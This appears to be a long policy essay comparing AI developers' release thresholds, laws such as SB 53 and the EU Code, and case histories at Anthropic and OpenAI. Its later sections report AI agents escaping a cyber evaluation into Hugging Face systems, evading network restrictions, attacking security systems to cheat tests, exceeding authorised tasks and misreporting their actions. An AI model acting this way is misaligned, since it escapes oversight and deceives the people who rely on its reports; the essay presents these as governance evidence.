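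But the comparison also lets the standard drift. When a developer publishes a stronger model, models just below it move into L1 without becoming safer. Each approved L2 release can then become the reference for the next one, which is a version of the risk creep described earlier. DeepSeek limits this at the upper levels with a *red-line analysis*, which assesses how close a model's remaining risk is to limits it must not cross. It bases the red lines on a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers where the model will run, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. The analysis therefore includes circumstances that a capability score omits, but DeepSeek doesn't require it for L1 models.

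OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have proposed capability limits on a common scale for all developers (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Each company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. They favour basing the scale on *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A value of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

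Perplexity would make a poor gate by itself, although it is easy to measure and tends to improve as models are scaled up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different companies' perplexity values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore get better at finding software flaws while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

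### Who decides and what follows

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also helps choose outside reviewers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, but management can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. DeepSeek gives its policy to an ethics committee of at least seven people from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when needed.

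These arrangements leave the decision with people whose company benefits from a launch. Anthropic partly offsets this by showing the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and protecting those who report violations. It must also get an outside review if a report covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits information important for judging the risk. The reviewer may publish disagreements, which could embarrass the company, but can't stop a release. Anthropic asks for the reviewer's comments within 30 days of sending the report and can make its decision before receiving them.

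A model can cross a risk threshold and still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which meets the company's Critical cybersecurity threshold, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users with the protections it had built for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI built that model to find and exploit security flaws, so blocking such work would defeat its purpose. The main alternative is to restrict who can use it. A release rule should therefore specify which combination of access and safeguards each level allows.

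Anthropic's table of thresholds lists its own plans beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For the lower weapons threshold, it commits to maintaining protections such as filters, access controls and monitoring for attempts to get around them. For the higher one, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to more uses. The industry recommendation is that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to bypass the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic does not promise to meet that recommendation unconditionally, so reading it as a release condition would overstate how strict the policy is.

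### Exceptions for competitors

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar one. Suppose other companies' models already add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a company's new model would add 1 in 10,000. If the company's limit is 1 in 100,000, the new model would exceed it tenfold but increase the existing risk by only a tenth. A company that considers only the relative increase can justify a release that its own limit forbids. If several companies reason this way, the total risk rises with each release, a pattern called risk creep.

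OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, although the public notice at least gives others a chance to challenge them.

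Anthropic's policy, by contrast, commits it to delay only under certain competitive conditions. Anthropic will delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a model beyond the automated-research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop delaying earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

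Neither commitment covers a close race in which nobody knows how safe the competitors are, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It adopted this approach because it feared that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report only if the decision to proceed relies heavily on a comparison with other developers' risks.

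Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also warned that whether the company adopted the recommended protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. DeepSeek needs no exception for other developers, because their models already determine its levels.

A new rule could combine the better parts of these clauses by requiring the company to identify the competitor's model, publish its reasons and obtain board approval before relaxing a safeguard. An expiry date would also help, since an exception made for one launch could otherwise become the normal standard.

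| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 framework and November 2026 stages | Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | DeepSeek, December 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps covered | Release and some internal use, mostly through risk reports | Research, internal use and release | Release and some large-scale internal use | Online service and public weights, separately |
| Threshold | Described abilities, with some numbers for AI research | Described abilities, High and Critical | Described "critical capability levels" | Position relative to other models, L1 to L3 |
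| Main evidence | Argument about remaining risk and benefits | Capability and safeguard reports, safety cases | Early-warning tests and safety cases | Tests without service protections, red-line analysis |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust in some cases | Management, with board oversight | Internal governance bodies | Ethics committee approves L2 releases |
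| Consequence | Stronger safeguards; delay under stated competitive conditions | Safeguards before deployment, and during development if Critical | Review of the safety case before launch | No public weights at L3 without an adequate margin |
| Competitors | Determine when Anthropic must delay | May justify looser requirements | May affect adoption of protections | Determine a model's level |

### An invented model under DeepSeek's rule

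Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called Heron and wants to publish its weights. The company switches off the protections of its online service and gives Heron 100 tasks in each risk area. The whole example is hypothetical, including the scores below.

| Risk area | Heron | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 48 | 45 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 61 | 50 | 60 | L3 |
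| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 44 | 58 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 52 | L1 |

According to Inc. Russia, L3 applies to a model that reaches the frontier in any one area. Heron trails the frontier in three areas but leads by one point on the biology tasks. That lead is well within the random error of a 100-task test, so a repeat could place Heron in L2. DeepSeek should either run more tasks or treat such a narrow result as L3.

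At L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if a red-line analysis shows an adequate safety margin. Suppose specialists conclude that a model scoring 70 on the biology tasks would enable a small group to make a dangerous pathogen. With a standard error of 5 points, the method from the previous section puts the line for action at 70 − 1.645 × 5, or 61.8, so Heron narrowly passes with a score of 61.

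That calculation covers only the model as DeepSeek tested it. Anyone who downloads Heron can train it further on biology papers. If earlier models gained 10 points from such training, Heron could reach 71, above the red line. The analysis then can't show an adequate margin, so DeepSeek has to withhold the weights. It could still offer Heron online if a filter on dangerous biology questions passed the separate assessment for online access.

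DeepSeek can postpone the download, substitute another version or restrict some abilities. Suppose it removes hazardous biology material from the training data, trains a new version and gets a score of 46. A 10-point gain from later training would still leave this version well below 70. Its biology level is L1, but its cyber score still makes it L2 overall. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, an L2 release requires a red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval, and DeepSeek must consider releasing the model in stages. The ethics committee can approve releasing the weights if the cyber analysis is also satisfactory.

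Suppose that, before DeepSeek retrains anything, another company publishes weights that score 65 on biology and 50 on cyberattacks. The original Heron is now below the strongest open-weight model in every area, so it becomes L1. DeepSeek could publish it after routine evaluation, without a red-line analysis, although users could still train it to 71. The other company's model may already have made that ability available, so Heron's release might add little, but the red-line analysis was the step that would have tested this. If the threshold were a fixed ability instead, Heron's classification would stay the same and DeepSeek would need an explicit exception.

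### What the law adds

A company can rewrite its own framework, but legislation can require the company to publish a framework and let outsiders check its work, and give an authority the power to stop a release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly regulates what developers publish. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a new frontier model and notifying the state of serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 and also applies its main duties to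 developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The more serious effect may be that companies write vaguer frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break.

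Companies may also keep their legal obligations apart from their voluntary ones. Anthropic covers California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It kept its broader Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Someone assessing whether a release condition is legally enforceable therefore has to check which document contains it.

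European law imposes more duties on providers of models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, whatever their revenue. Providers that sign the Code of Practice must adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted sample text for one. In METR's version, the developer compares its risk assessment with a set of risk tiers, then judges whether its safeguards are effective enough for the measured risk. Signatories also commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code is therefore formally a binding gate, although each provider proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

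The Code also requires independent outside evaluations in many cases. A signatory can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess risks, but it doesn't require an audit. Anthropic has volunteered for a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. That check doesn't cover whether its decisions were safe, so a company could follow every step, make a poor judgement and still pass.

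Under European law, a fine of 3 per cent of global turnover would cost the company with $20 billion in annual turnover $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which could cost the company more if the restrictions lasted and would constrain even a company willing to pay the fine. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to block a release.

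The US federal government has relied on voluntary testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration finalised its testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by September, so outsiders couldn't tell what standards it applied. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the test results or disclose whether a company had taken part.

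## How developers have behaved under release thresholds

Anthropic has worked under a published release threshold for longer than any other AI company. It issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The policy committed Anthropic to having a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), once a model reached a certain level of capability. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready.

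The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made this exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

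Much of what outsiders know about working under this policy comes from Anthropic, which reviewed it in February 2026, and from Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. Both were explaining why the old policy had to change, so they had a reason to stress its faults. Karnofsky also praised the old policy, which runs against that interest, though Anthropic also benefits when people believe its safety policies work.

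### Filters against weapons misuse

The ASL-3 rules for released models mainly concerned people with modest skills and resources who might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. To meet these rules, Anthropic built classifiers that check what users send and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for the models that needed them. Anthropic credits the policy with leading it to develop the classifiers. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company wouldn't have become as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

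Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers without making those systems too slow or expensive. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same checks. These people had different managers and other priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that could affect that goal. Karnofsky expects that without it, some teams would have prioritized stopping jailbreaks and others wouldn't have, which would have left the protection weak because so many parts have to work at once.

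Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that gathering the information showed staff where their protections were weakest. The report continued to affect decisions. When someone proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, a colleague would often point out that they'd have to explain it in the next update.

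Karnofsky isn't sure that jailbreaks deserved so much of Anthropic's attention. Neither he nor the company estimates how many attacks the filters prevented, or what the same staff would otherwise have done. His account is good evidence that the threshold changed what people worked on, since he saw it happen and was arguing for a different policy, but it is weaker evidence that the change reduced risk enough to justify the effort.

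The policy influenced competitors too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies built comparable filters for biology. Anthropic's chief executive describes recruiting as one way such practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give competitors a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

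### Security work concentrated on a few measures

ASL-3 also required better protection against theft of the model's weights. According to Karnofsky, the requirement led to more ambitious security work across the company, but much of that work went into a few measures that seemed especially important to meeting it. The main one was a limit on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need almost 28 hours to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.

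Karnofsky considers the limit a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic may have neglected ordinary security as a result, meaning the many small improvements that make a company generally harder to attack. The limit slows the theft of a very large file, but it does little against an intruder who wants to read internal messages or tamper with a training run. An outsider who checked only whether Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard wouldn't see any such neglect.

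Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders, in which case Anthropic would probably have met it without the data limit.

He concludes that a threshold motivates people best when its requirements are ambitious but achievable. The filters turned out to be both, though nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Anthropic had chosen its requirements based on what would make the risk low, without asking whether staff could meet them in time.

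### Pressure on the assessment

People at Anthropic generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to mean protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps making the filters strong enough to resist them as well. These levels would apply once a model could help with the more advanced kinds of weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND, in a report Anthropic cites, judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

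This weakened the motivation that ASL-3 had provided. Staff could work on long-shot projects that would probably waste their time, or improve security step by step and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

Karnofsky reports that the policy put "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's judgement of risk. Staff knew that if they declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

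Invented figures can illustrate why the pressure would grow between ASL-3 and ASL-4. Suppose a slightly generous reading of the tests raises the chance of a "not crossed" finding by five percentage points. If crossing the threshold means $20 million of work on filters, that reading is worth $1 million to the company. If crossing means a delay that costs $5 billion, it is worth $250 million, even if the tests and staff are the same.

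Karnofsky's testimony about the pressure is credible, but his assurance that nobody gave in to it is hard to assess. People who make a judgement under pressure can't easily tell whether the pressure affected it, and he advised on these decisions himself. Someone with no stake in the launch would have to judge the same evidence separately to check. Anthropic's policy at the time didn't make its findings depend on such a check.

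### The zone of ambiguity

Biased staff could do little harm if the tests gave clear results, but the results were less clear than Anthropic had expected. The company had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed an important threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Instead, some models clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell definitively whether they had crossed it.

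Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

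In the earlier example of a safety margin, where the limit was 0.50, the developer could confidently place a model below the limit only if it scored under 0.418, and above the limit only if it scored over 0.582. For scores in between, whether the model passes the gate depends on whether the developer has to prove it safe or someone else has to prove it dangerous. A model exactly at the limit would pass 5 per cent of the time under the first rule and 95 per cent of the time under the second.

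A longer test would narrow that gap, but it wouldn't do much to solve Anthropic's problem in biology. It is unclear how much a model with a high score would help someone working in a real laboratory, and adding questions wouldn't settle that.

Anthropic accepted the burden of showing that the risk was low, and it activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic could take the precaution and carry on with its business because ASL-3 meant filters and better security.

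At the higher levels, the same burden of proof would have required Anthropic to pause on evidence few outsiders would find convincing. Karnofsky thought other people would see this as a false alarm. He expected Anthropic to spend a long time unable to show that risks were low before anyone could show that they were high. But if a developer assumes the worst only when precautions are easy to take, its threshold gives the least protection against the most serious potential harms.

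### Version 3.0

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, about a year after Karnofsky began pushing for the change. He thought Anthropic had been trying to do three things with one list of thresholds and safeguards: advise the whole industry, report on risk and motivate the company. The new version uses the industry recommendations and Risk Reports described earlier for the first two, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap for the third. The roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic intends to reach but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

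| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release, with an exception for competitors' behaviour | No general commitment to pause |
| Starting point | Strict future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors lacked them | Existing safeguards, which Anthropic would strengthen if competitors did or if it had a clear lead |
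| Weight theft by states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one set at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, set at two years of progress in one |
| Assessment of risk | A case that the model was below a threshold or had the required safeguards | A report on the level of risk, with no fixed consequence |

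Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had, so the change weakened only its promises for the future. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it had strong evidence that they were more effective and it could match them at a similar cost.

Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model reached the lower of two research thresholds, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Replacing the two thresholds with one removed that duty, which Anthropic might soon have had to carry out. It also meant that staff no longer had to judge whether a model had reached the lower threshold, which Anthropic had admitted that month was becoming harder and more subjective.

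Karnofsky expects the Risk Reports to be more honest because a bad finding no longer forces the company to stop. Williams and Freund agree that this removes a perverse incentive but see a drawback. A pause would strongly signal to the public that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report that called the risk unacceptable but justified the release anyway wouldn't get the same reaction. Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment causes alarm.

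There is some early evidence on whether goals motivate people without the threat of a pause. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding them, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing its results with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself and had said beforehand that it was moderately confident of success. The case supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get work done, but it does not show whether the company would put the same effort into a goal that interfered with a launch.

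### The dispute over binding commitments

Critics of version 3.0 mostly didn't defend the policy it replaced. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it. In April 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic did well to announce the change before it had to break a commitment. But he argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, and that it should face consequences even if the decision was right.

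The dispute is partly about how firm the commitment had been. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would pause whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, quoted this passage to a critic who doubted that Anthropic had committed to pause under clear conditions. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. He also set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause, and the odds had fallen to about zero.

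Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, answers that none of the versions made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend. He concedes that he and his colleagues made the policy sound firmer than it was, and that it played some part in recruitment. Williams and Freund note that the exception for competitors had made every commitment conditional in principle, but they think Anthropic failed to correct a widespread impression that the pause was binding. The critics have the better case on this point, because it is unfair for a company to gain trust and employees from a strict reading of its policy and later rely on a looser one.

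The sides also disagree about what causes motivated reasoning. The critics think a company that can decide at launch whether a risk is acceptable will find reasons to accept it, and Mowshowitz expects companies to excuse almost anything by saying "the other developers are worse". Karnofsky thinks that if crossing a threshold has fixed consequences the company can't bear, staff will find reasons to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

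These claims are compatible. A company that wants to launch can argue about what the tests show or about what to do with the results. A binding pause rules out the second argument, which puts more pressure on how the tests are interpreted. An advisory report reduces that pressure but lets the company's interests influence the decision. Which is worse depends on how clear the tests are and who judges them. If the tests give clear answers, or outsiders interpret them, staff have little room to distort the result and a binding rule works well. Anthropic's higher thresholds combined unclear tests, assessment by its own staff and a severe consequence, so it is unsurprising that Karnofsky felt pressure there.

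Karnofsky and Mowshowitz both rely on embarrassment to enforce a safety policy. Karnofsky doubts that anyone at Anthropic ever put the safety requirements above every other aim, and thinks they mattered because staff knew that leaders had publicly promised to meet them. He expects the Roadmap to work for the same reason. But he also complains that people treat any loosening of such a policy as dishonourable, which makes bad rules hard to fix. Mowshowitz replies that this anger was what enforced the policy. This is awkward for Karnofsky, because the public can hardly embarrass a company for missing its goals while judging each revision of those goals purely on its merits. His complaint has some force when a rule turns out to be harmful, since anger at every change would keep that rule in place.

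People also disagree about whether a pause by one company would do any good. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training while competitors raced ahead. Karnofsky thinks some of those competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. Both think Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier, while the overall danger would hardly fall. Mowshowitz objects that a leading company that publicly gives up on restraint makes others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Williams and Freund accept that developers face a real collective action problem, but they argue that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had.

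Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They compare three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer this third choice because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

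Their comparison assumes that a pause is the only serious consequence, although they also suggest others, including a minimum level of staff or investment for the Roadmap goals and mandatory board approval for any release above a certain capability. A company can meet these requirements whatever its competitors do. The requirements would be binding without giving staff a reason to deny that a model had crossed the threshold. But they are much weaker than a pause, so they wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks that some models shouldn't exist yet.

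### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI has also revised its limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium risk". In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this limit with a rule that allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. It also included an exception for competitors' releases that could extend even to a critical-risk model. Two months later, its models were approaching the High risk level for biology. The timing fits the critics' claim that companies drop promises that are about to restrict them. It could also fit OpenAI having learned to build better safeguards since it wrote the old limit.

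In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity. Astra had no part in the July attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI restricted its work several times over the next two months.

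| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or limited | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Some frontier training, for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | It couldn't rule out the Critical level |
| Until 28 August | A large training run for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements for training |
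| 1 September | Access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Astra met the Critical threshold |
| Late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got around network restrictions |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on honesty and staying within its authorised task |

OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in 25 days, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer,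 and combined several flaws to take full control of an operating system.

OpenAI faced much less ambiguity in judging its models' cybersecurity risk than Anthropic did in judging biological risk. A model that breaks into a hardened browser during a test has carried out the dangerous act itself, and experts can check within hours that the attack works. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. The speed of OpenAI's finding is therefore a poor guide to how a company would handle a threshold when the evidence is less direct.

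The consequence was also easier to accept, because OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at this level but not for a pause of any fixed length. Even so, Constantin reported that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks and warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It then judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model in September, giving a small group of testers first access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

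Karnofsky's theory can explain this, because OpenAI had less reason to deny that Astra had crossed a threshold when crossing it didn't block the launch. The critics can explain it just as well, since even the highest threshold in the framework didn't stop a release the company wanted. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to announce the finding, because customers who defend networks want a model that is good at finding flaws.

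The evidence for the safeguards came mostly from OpenAI. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards and found that it carried out unauthorised simulated attacks more often than earlier models, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

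The threshold's effect is also hard to separate from that of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both as reasons for slowing down and strengthening its protections. OpenAI had just suffered a serious security failure and might have tightened its controls even without a threshold. There is no similar company with a similar model and no such threshold to compare it with, and no way to observe what OpenAI would have done without the attack.

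### GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks after OpenAI declared Astra Critical and went ahead, it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting back to the user.

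Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and the problem was partly a side effect of this improvement. A persistent agent is more useful, but it may also treat a missing permission as an obstacle to work around. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said the right balance was difficult to find, and OpenAI decided to study what had gone wrong while it continued to refine the model.

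OpenAI gave up a planned release because its staff judged that the model's behaviour wasn't good enough, although no published capability threshold required it to. This suggests that a developer may stop a launch without a binding commitment. In November, OpenAI cited the decision as an example of how it paces its work.

But OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone, since customers don't want an agent that misreports what it has done to their files. It also made the decision under close scrutiny. A week earlier, an agent in training had reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That incident involved a different model, but it led OpenAI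 to halt similar work on its most capable systems. A harder test of voluntary restraint would be a model that behaved well and pleased customers but was dangerous only in the hands of a few users.

OpenAI said that pausing training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. Anthropic had made much the same argument for version 3.0. The argument carries some weight because two competitors agree on it, but both would also benefit if people blamed the absence of common rules for the risks they take.

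### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its general commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. Amodei called the delays costly and said they weren't a response to any particular safety problem. The announcement came eleven days after the company's stock market debut.

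No capability threshold triggered the delay. Amodei presented it as a voluntary first step towards the rules he wants governments to adopt. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since no requirement in the company's policy prompted the delay, and six weeks may not count as significant.

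In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period, though he hadn't specified how long. Replying to Amodei's essay, he wrote that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that even its best practices remain "woefully inadequate".

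## Letting a risk check decide what an AI agent may do alone

Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of commands when asked about them one at a time, but accepted only 61 per cent of plans, in which Claude lists its intended steps before starting work. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 and suspected that many users were approving commands by reflex.

The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all commands. A user may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. The settings users chose are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share was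 growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

People who face too many approval requests stop reading them, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these, and prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files contributed to 31. The reports cover only sessions that went wrong, so they can't show how much the risk rises when someone turns the prompts off.

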